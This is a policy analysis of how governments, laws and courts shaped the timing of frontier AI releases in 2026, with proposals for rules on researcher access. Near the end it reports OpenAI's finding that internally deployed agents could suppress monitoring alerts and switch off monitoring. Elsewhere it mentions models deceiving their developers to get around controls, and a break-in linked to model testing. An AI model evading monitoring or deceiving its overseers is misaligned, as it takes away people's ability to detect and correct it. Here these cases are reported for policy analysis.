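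Accounts differ on how much say the government had in choosing OpenAI's partners. According to The National, OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. The Associated Press reported that customers needed the administration's approval, and the Miami Herald reported that OpenAI had agreed to have customers approved one at a time. Sam Altman wrote that he had no objection to extensive safety testing, but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers". His complaint suggests that the government did more than receive a list of partners.

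OpenAI said Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at attacking, and that it did not cross the company's risk threshold. OpenAI's rules therefore apparently did not require it to hold the model back, though the company also cited uncertainty about the risks as a reason for a phased release. GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July.

| Model | Who waited | From | Until | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
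| Mythos 5 | Approved US organisations | 12 June | 26 June | 14 |
| Mythos 5 | Its other users, including those abroad | 12 June | 30 June, at the earliest | 18 |
| Fable 5 | Everyone | 12 June | 30 June, at the earliest | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Everyone except about 20 customers | 26 June | 9 July | 13 |

The end dates for Anthropic's models are the days on which the government gave permission.

### A legal power that no court tested

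Lutnick cited two legal provisions. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows the Commerce Department to place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The second, a regulation, allows the department to tell a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that its product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

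Both are hard to apply to a chatbot. A customer in Toronto who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer, while the model stays on computers elsewhere. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq, notes that Commerce advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that Commerce didn't already have it.

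The lawyers also found no precedent for treating a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. They found none for using the military intelligence rule, which is tied to particular countries, to restrict all foreigners. But they thought the models' reported abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for its concern. Brian Egan, a former State Department legal adviser, described the controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

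The challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes AI tools for lawyers and has developers in Canada. It asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, partly because it said Commerce had exceeded its authority. In its complaint, quoted in Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*, Legion argued that AI was moving so fast that a company could never regain the competitive position it lost during a suspension. An 18-day access gap is long enough for a rival with a different supplier to ship a better product. But Legion could still use older Claude models and other companies' models, so its claim that the harm was "existential" is hard to accept without more evidence.

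Legion dropped the case by 7 July, after the government had withdrawn the order (Sawicki 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). No judge decided whether the order was lawful, so Commerce can issue another like it. Courts rarely settle a new legal question in 18 days, so the government can delay a release for a few weeks using a legal argument that might eventually lose in court.

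In September, a divided appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude from its supply chain on national security grounds, Law360 reported in *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. The case was about the government's own purchasing, which is very different from stopping a company from selling to others, but it shows that some judges will accept national security reasons for action against an AI company.

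### Secret rules and an unclear list

In July, the dispute moved from individual models to the lists of early users. On 14 July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that coordinates finding and fixing software flaws. Three days later, CNBC reported that the administration was taking over decisions about who got new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the partner lists of Project Glasswing and Daybreak now needed government approval.

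A White House official denied that the government approved or rejected releases. The official told CNBC that cooperation was voluntary and that companies still decided when and how widely to release their models, according to *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, Reporter.gr's Greek account of CNBC's report. That account also describes government approval as something the new system could introduce, not something already in force.

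Gold Eagle probably doesn't give the government any such power. The National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* explains that Gold Eagle carries out a different section of the June order and doesn't change how models are reviewed. But the section on model review invites developers to choose trusted partners together with the government. Officials could use that section to influence the lists of partners without any formal right to approve them, and a company that had just seen Anthropic lose two products might not refuse.

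On 4 August, the White House showed developers its framework for the voluntary reviews but did not publish it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to do so. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) gives the known details, citing people familiar with the process and other press reports. The framework covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose a national security risk, but one source said that neither term was clearly defined. Developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch, and several officials, rather than a single agency, run the review.

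The review can last up to 30 calendar days, or 20 to 22 weekdays, which is about as long as the example testing window in the EU's code. Testing a nearly finished model also keeps evaluators from reporting on an outdated checkpoint. But the whole review then delays the launch, whereas testers who start with an earlier checkpoint can do much of their work while training continues.

The framework reportedly also limits employees' access to a model during its review. If this applies to all internal use, the developer would lose the model's help with its own research for up to a month, and its staff would have less of an advantage over outsiders. Companies would also have a reason to submit a model as late as possible or to ask for a short review. It is unclear how strict the limit is, or whether safety staff could keep testing the model during the review.

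Outsiders had learned little more by the autumn. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 27 August that the NSA's deputy director would not name the participating companies. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was final but still unpublished.

That month, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted-partner programme as possibly one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America, but poorly understood outside the administration. Companies hoping to join could not look up who belonged or how to qualify. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic publish some conditions for their own programmes, so a government role could make early access harder to understand than it was when developers chose alone.

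### The October and November releases

Little is publicly known about how the government reviewed the models released that autumn, and their release dates are only weak evidence. On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unanswered, among other questions, which models the framework covered and who could see the document.

Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners two weeks before selling it to other customers. This matches the order's sequence, and the gap is close to Sol's 13 days. But Google had its own safety reasons for releasing Argon in stages and might have done so without the order.

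OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. A full 30-day review would have had to begin by 18 October, only 20 days after the news that OpenAI had shelved the previous version. OpenAI could have had a nearly finished replacement by then, but the government may have taken less than 30 days or not reviewed the model at all. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November. If both models had full reviews, officials were examining them at the same time for about three weeks. The reviewers would need enough staff to handle such overlaps without causing delays.

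Conner also asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. It evidently does not prevent all sharing. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, published in the autumn, lists NATO, ENISA and national cyber agencies in France, Germany and Poland among the users of its cyber models. OpenAI does not say whether these organizations needed American approval, or how much later than American partners they got access.

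### Security, favouritism and secrecy

The administration's argument is mainly about cyberattacks. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen the country's cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure. Early access lets officials look for threats before a model is widely available, and the government has many networks to defend. It may also know things about foreign attackers that a developer doesn't. Competition can push developers to release too early, so there is a reasonable case for someone outside the company to have a say in the timing.

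OpenAI accepted a short delay but argued that this kind of government access process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps tools from developers, businesses, security professionals and international partners who could use them. The last two groups matter most for the government's own argument, since a delay that stops defenders from fixing their software leaves that software less secure.

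Critics of the Anthropic order also disputed its factual basis. At least 100 AI executives, security experts and academics wrote to Lutnick and the national cyber director about the government's actions. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, said almost nobody in his industry believed the facts justified the order. But Sacks accused Anthropic of recklessly releasing Fable 5 (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026)). A month later, he warned that too much bureaucracy could cause the United States to lose its lead in AI.

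Some suspect political favour partly because the administration had earlier quarrelled with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had declared a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had to withdraw its models completely, while OpenAI could begin with 20 customers. But OpenAI had shown officials its model before the launch, while Anthropic's was already on sale when Amazon reported a flaw. Amazon is also a major backer of Anthropic and had little to gain from hurting it. The evidence doesn't prove favouritism. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, made a stronger objection, which applies even if officials acted in good faith. They were deciding "company by company", without a law or any oversight, so nobody could check their reasons.

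Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret. Developers could train models to pass a published test, and the questions might reveal what the government knows about attacks. These reasons don't justify hiding the procedure, since the government could publish how long reviews take, who chooses the partners and how an excluded company can appeal without revealing any questions. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to regulating such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules".

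The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, so their developers avoid a delay. But Nolan reports that some smaller developers fear customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. The omission also weakens the security argument, because open models from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are among those that worry US officials most.

Foreign customers had the least influence over these decisions. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the June order showed Washington could cut off allies' access to a frontier model overnight. It predicts that other countries will rely more on open models, including Chinese ones, or try to build their own. Asked about the restrictions, a State Department representative told The National that American dominance in technology was compatible with protecting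 critical technologies. That response does little for foreign customers such as a European hospital that has built its systems around a model it may lose without notice.

### How much control developers kept

The government showed that it could delay or interrupt a release, but it did not gain the power to bring one forward. Developers still decide what to train, how long to use a model internally and when to submit it for review. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it cited its own safety standard and announced no government order.

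Government review can also widen the access gap. Suppose a developer's staff use a model for three months before submitting it and keep using it throughout a 30-day review, and partners then get it 13 days before the public. The release lag grows from three months to about 4.4. If uplift doubles every four months, outsiders' disadvantage rises from a factor of 1.7 to about 2.1.

How voluntary the review is depends on what would happen to a company that refused. OpenAI agreed to the restricted preview of Sol two weeks after Anthropic lost its models, and called the preview the strongest path to wider availability. OpenAI may have thought the request reasonable, but it also had good reason to expect that refusing could lead to a longer delay. As long as Commerce might use export controls again, developers have to consider the government's wishes even when no rule binds them.

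The published milestones of the White House Accord, which six companies signed in September, do not give the government any further say over release dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would hire external auditors by the end of the year and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). These measures could affect a launch if an auditor found a serious problem, but the company would still decide whether to delay it.

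So far, developers have caused longer delays than the government. Anthropic kept Mythos-class abilities from the public for 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, while the government kept Fable 5 off the market for 18 days. But the government's delay was harder to plan for, because customers were already using Fable 5 and lost access on the day the letter arrived. Customers who wanted Mythos Preview knew from the start that they would have to wait.

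## Legal duties about timing, and proposals for new ones

The restrictions of June 2026 came from a letter to one company and a request to another. The European Union and three American states have instead created general duties for every large developer. Most of these duties are deadlines for telling a government or the public about a model, and the developer still chooses when to release it.

### During training

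The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the Commission may hear about a model months before its release.

The American laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and place their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. None of them requires a developer to announce a training run. New York's RAISE Act comes closest. The governor signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general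 business law* (2026), which contains the law's text, forbids a large developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. But the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", a set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights, so it applies well before a launch.

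### Before and during internal deployment

These laws don't require developers to get permission before their staff start using a model. In California and New York, the framework must describe how the company reviews risks when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack largely unsupervised, or evading control.

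A California developer can replace the three-month schedule with another "reasonable" one by informing the state in writing, while a New York developer needs the state's agreement. Either way, the state may learn about a model late. If a developer reports at the end of each quarter and its staff begin using a model on 1 July, the state receives the first summary covering it on 30 September. That summary might not name the model, because the laws require risk assessments, not a list of models in use.

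A California Legislature analysis shows that lawmakers made these summaries confidential and removed risk assessments of internally used models from SB 53's public disclosure requirements.

The EU AI Act mostly does not cover purely internal use of a model, unless that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. It is unclear how this rule applies to a developer that keeps its best model unreleased but uses it to write the code for everything it sells.

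### Before release

A developer that has signed the EU's code of practice must give the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model and its risks by the time it puts the model on the European market. It can take up to 15 more business days if it acts in good faith and submits an interim report on time. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report, so the developer can submit it and launch the model the same day.

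Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act against these developers. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can therefore keep a model from European customers, but the Act gives it no power to make a developer release one sooner. A developer that finds complying with the European duties slow can also launch elsewhere first.

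California and New York require developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model. A large developer must also summarise its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though it could comply by reporting that none did.

Both laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, but exclude access mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A limited release therefore counts as deployment, so a developer that gives its model to 200 companies must publish the report then, even if the public waits months for access. The developer can still let evaluators in early without having to publish anything sooner.

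Lawmakers in California and New York considered stricter rules. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required extensive testing before launch, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, described in MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, would have banned developers from releasing a model they judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final text has no such ban.

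### At fixed intervals

Developers in California and New York must review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A company could apparently drop a commitment and release a model that would have violated it before publishing either one.

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028 to examine their compliance, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* reports that most of the law's other duties also start in 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls independent verification a significant addition to laws that otherwise rely on what developers report about themselves.

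The industry group TechNet objected that the audits would force private firms to make "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The worry is fair when frameworks contain phrases such as "sufficiently minimize". Anthropic supported the bill. California had also considered annual audits, but the final law left them out. They would have begun only in 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to a California Assembly analysis.

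An annual audit can't delay a particular release, because it reviews what the company has already done. If the auditors come each January, a model released in November will have been out for two months before they review it. Their findings can still affect how the company prepares the next release.

### After an incident

Under the EU code, developers have 2 days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. California allows 15 days from discovery. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

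The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. In California and New York, losing control of a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury. An event without casualties can still count if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. If a model breaks into another company's systems and nobody is hurt, the break-in may therefore not count.

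Incident reports are also confidential, though California will begin publishing anonymised totals in 2027 and New York in 2028. The deadlines therefore mainly help governments learn of accidents sooner.

| Trigger | Law | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training passes 10^25 operations, or the developer learns that it will | EU AI Act | 2 weeks | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
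| Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state | New York | Statement on file beforehand, renewed at least every 2 years | Office in the Department of Financial Services | $1,000 a day |
| Assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | California | Every 3 months, or a schedule the developer sets | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| Assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | New York | Every 3 months, or an agreed schedule | Same New York office | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
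| Assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Illinois | Regularly | State emergency agency | Civil action by the Attorney General |
| Placing a model on the EU market | EU code | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | AI Office | None under the code itself, but fines under the Act |
| Deploying a new or substantially changed model | California, New York, Illinois from 2028 | Before or at deployment | The public | As above for each state |
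| Yearly audit | Illinois, from 2028 | Once a year | State emergency agency and Attorney General, with a redacted summary for the public | Civil action by the Attorney General |
| Serious incident | EU code | 2 to 15 days | AI Office | None under the code itself, but fines under the Act |
| Critical safety incident | California | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
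| Critical safety incident | New York, Illinois from 2028 | 72 hours, or 24 hours in imminent danger | The state's AI office or emergency agency; in Illinois also the Attorney General | As above for each state |

A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a penalty of up to €600 million in the EU, but at most $1 million for a first violation in New York. The federal government could also override the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and Illinois passed its law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

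### What the laws leave to developers

None of these laws requires a developer to release a model, let researchers use one by a certain date, reserve computing power for safety research, or keep a retired model available.

A duty to release models would be hard to defend, since it could force a company to sell something it considers dangerous, but there is less justification for having no deadline for giving researchers access. The EU code goes furthest on researcher access. Its signatories promise independent evaluators free access to models on the market, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, and promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith. These promises come close to a safe harbour, but they apply only after release, and the developer sets the criteria for choosing the evaluators.

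SB 53 requires a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, by 1 January 2027, but only if the state funds the planning. Even if California built the cluster, developers would not have to contribute their own chips or give its users access to a model.

### The White House Accord and the California suit

The White House Accord is a one-page voluntary agreement that President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes it at length. The companies commit to monitor their models "during training and deployment". An internal team and an outside auditor will check that the controls work, and a committee of independent directors will make sure the company fixes any problems. But the quoted text does not require these checks to be finished before a release.

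The companies also don't share an auditor or a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so a check could take two days at one company and two months at another. The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A federal task force announced on 4 October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), which puts the deadline around the beginning of February 2027.

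California's suit could affect timing more directly. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports the state's claim that the Hugging Face break-in was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state is relying on its general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The state wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If each of the 80 alleged incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000, though a court could count violations differently.

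A court order to change how OpenAI works would matter far more. If a judge barred it from testing dangerous models without better isolation, OpenAI might have to pause tests and training until it had built that isolation, which would delay later releases. The press accounts of the case include no demand for a particular release date.

The complaint also cites an early October report in which OpenAI said it had discovered that agents deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified. There is some truth in this, because the figure of 80 comes from OpenAI's own reports to the state, and a company that looks harder for incidents, or reports them more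 openly, will appear worse than one that doesn't.

California's attorney general approved OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement that requires an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. If OpenAI skipped a review, the state might also be able to act under this agreement, even if no one had been harmed.

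The Russian trade site Sostav reported that a few days before California sued, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a separate suit to make OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX suspend further AI development. If it succeeded, the suit would delay the companies' future models but would not help outsiders use existing ones.

### A model finished in July and released in November

A single example makes it easier to compare proposals for stricter rules. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 July 2026 and its staff start using it that day. Some partner companies get access on 1 October, and the model goes on general release on 2 November, 124 days after the staff got it. If research uplift doubles every four months, outsiders who have to wait until November fall behind by a factor of about 2.

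Under current law, the European Commission would know from the training notice that the model was coming. On 30 September, California might receive a summary of the risks from the model's internal use. The public would get a transparency report on 1 October, because the partners' access counts as deployment. Researchers without a contract would have to wait another month to try the model.

### A published access policy

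In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, Kembery and Reed (2024) called developers' access decisions "ad hoc, opaque, and lacking in empirical support". They proposed that each developer publish a "responsible access policy" as part of its safety framework. The developer would test how dangerous a model is under each form of access. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window might stop refusing after fine-tuning. The developer would also assess the skills, resources and goals of different groups of users.

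The company would then fill in a grid. The rows are governments, trusted auditors, researchers and the public, and the columns are forms of access, from a chat window to downloadable weights. Each cell shows whether the evidence supports giving that group that form of access, weighs against it or is still too weak to decide. The company would commit in advance to the conditions under which it would grant or withdraw access.

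Kembery and colleagues' position paper of the same year proposed that companies publish such criteria within 12 months, and that after 18 months governments consider making good practice compulsory and helping people who lose access. Both dates have passed. Google's conditions for its Fairwind partners cover part of the grid for one programme, but a biologist or an academic still can't look up when a developer will give them access to its next model.

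California could enforce such a policy without a new law if the developer included it in its SB 53 framework, since the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. But the risk of a fine gives companies a reason to write policies too vague to break. Kembery and Reed also acknowledge that a badly implemented policy could weaken support for legislation without improving decisions. Lawmakers could respond by requiring each policy to include details such as who may apply, the longest wait and how to appeal. A regulator could then fine a company for leaving them out.

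In the example, the policy alone would not change any dates. But a university team could have learned on 1 July when to expect the model and which test results might delay it, and planned its grant, staff and computing time accordingly.

### A guaranteed testing window

A law could bar developers from releasing a major new model until independent evaluators have had access to it for a minimum period, such as the 20 business days in the EU code. The AI Office or a state regulator could use access logs to check compliance. Unlike the code, the law would not let developers decide that a major model needs less time.

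Developers could object that the rule would delay every launch by a month, while rivals in countries without it would face no such delay. Security teams would also wait longer for tools that find flaws. This objection is strong for a company that releases a model as soon as it is finished, but much weaker for one that has been using the model internally for months.

In the example, 88 weekdays pass between completion and release. If evaluators started on 1 July, their 20 business days would end on 28 July, over three months before the launch. Even a week of repeat tests after retraining in October need not delay the launch. An exemption for minor updates and urgent security fixes would remove most of the remaining burden, though companies would be tempted to call a new model an update.

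### Notice of internal deployment

The law could also require developers to tell a regulator within five business days after their staff begin using a new model widely. The notice would describe the model's main capabilities, who was using it and how the company was monitoring it. A short public version could follow after 30 days.

New York might be able to introduce such a duty without another vote in the legislature, because the RAISE Act lets the state's AI office consider further reporting or publication requirements if they would improve safety and transparency. Illinois' auditors could later check whether a company had sent its notices on time.

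The hardest part of a notice requirement is deciding what counts as a new model. Developers produce many checkpoints, and reporting each one would overwhelm the regulator. Regulators could limit reporting to models used "extensively internally", a phrase already in law, and define that as, for instance, use by more than 100 employees or by agents with access to company systems. A notice could also alert thieves and rivals to a valuable model. A public notice could limit what rivals learn by revealing that a model exists and has crossed a capability threshold, but not how the company built it.

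In the example, the regulator would know about the model by 8 July instead of 30 September, and the public would know in early August. The regulator would have almost three months to ask what safeguards the model had. But the notice would not help anyone use the model.

### A deadline for admitting safety researchers

A stronger rule would give vetted safety organisations access to a model within a fixed time, say 30 days, of its first wide internal use. Every vetted organisation would get the same access on the same day, so a developer could not reward friendly evaluators with a head start. The access would also have to include versions with reduced safeguards for organisations that needed them.

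If developers decided who belongs on the list, they could leave out their critics. A government might favour its allies, as people suspected in the disputes of 2026. An independent board with published criteria and an appeals process would be better. A regulator could enforce the deadline with daily fines, provided they were much larger than New York's $1,000.

The case against this rule is that it would give more people access to a powerful model when its safeguards are least ready. One careless organisation could leak a dangerous capability that the developer had good reason to keep private. But developers have already given outsiders such access under contract, and logging and on-site work would limit the risk here too. A regulator could also allow a short delay if the developer showed that, for the same reason, it had stopped its own staff from using the model.

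That condition makes the deadline harder to evade, because a developer that delayed the deadline by keeping the model from its employees would lose the research advantage that creates the access gap.

In the example, researchers would get the model on 31 July. Their greatest disadvantage from release timing would fall from a factor of 2 to about 1.2, but they would still need enough computing power to use the model well.

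### Keeping retired models available

A preservation rule would require developers to store a model's weights for several years after withdrawing it and to run it for approved researchers a few times a year. SB 53 already requires developers to keep the unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, and lawmakers could choose the same period for weights. An auditor could check each year that the weights still exist and the model still runs.

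Storing an old model is cheap, since one with two trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up four terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running it is more expensive, because it needs many advanced chips and staff who remember how to set it up. Old weights are also worth stealing, especially if the model's safeguards were weak. Keeping the weights offline and running the model only on a few scheduled days would limit both the expense and the risk of theft, and researchers could share the running costs through grants.

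The rule should also cover models that never go on sale, because otherwise the developer could delete the version that caused an incident. Suppose, in the example, that the July version misbehaves in August and the developer retrains it before November. Investigators who could use only the November version might find nothing wrong.

### When protection widens the gap

Rules that postpone a release can protect the public from misuse and give evaluators time to find faults. But if employees keep using the model in the meantime, they get further ahead of everyone else. If a regulator added a compulsory 60-day wait to the example, the model would come out on 1 January 2027. The table shows how far behind employees each group would then be, at most, if uplift doubled every four months.

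| Rule | Researchers get the model | The public gets the model | Researchers' greatest disadvantage | The public's greatest disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 2 November | 2 November | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 60-day wait | 1 January | 1 January | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 30-day deadline for researchers | 31 July | 2 November | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Both rules | 31 July | 1 January | 1.2 | 2.8 |

If the wait were the only rule, the people best placed to find dangers in the model would fall further behind its developers. Having both rules would let a regulator postpone the public release without delaying vetted researchers. Ordinary customers, and researchers who aren't on the list, would still have to wait two months.

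A regulator could instead limit internal use during the wait, as the government's secret review framework reportedly does. That would stop staff from getting further ahead and reduce the danger from a model that acts on its own. But it could deprive the company's safety researchers of the best model to study and work with, so the limit would need an exception for them.

In a statement quoted by the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki made a broader argument against keeping models from the public. They wrote that the safer future is one in which "power is broadly distributed" and more people can help society adapt. They compared this with making cars safer through better roads and seat belts instead of stopping people from driving. Early access for 50 research organisations is not broad distribution, but those organisations could publish what they learn, which would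 give hospitals, schools and software companies more time to prepare.

The argument is weaker for models whose weights anyone can download, because a mistake with them can't be undone. Kembery and Reed advise particular caution with such access for this reason. But a developer that gives researchers access to a model on its own computers on 31 July can cut them off in August if something goes wrong. Time lost to an unnecessary delay can't be recovered either, so a regulator that imposes a wait should have to explain what it expects to learn and end the wait early if it learns it sooner.
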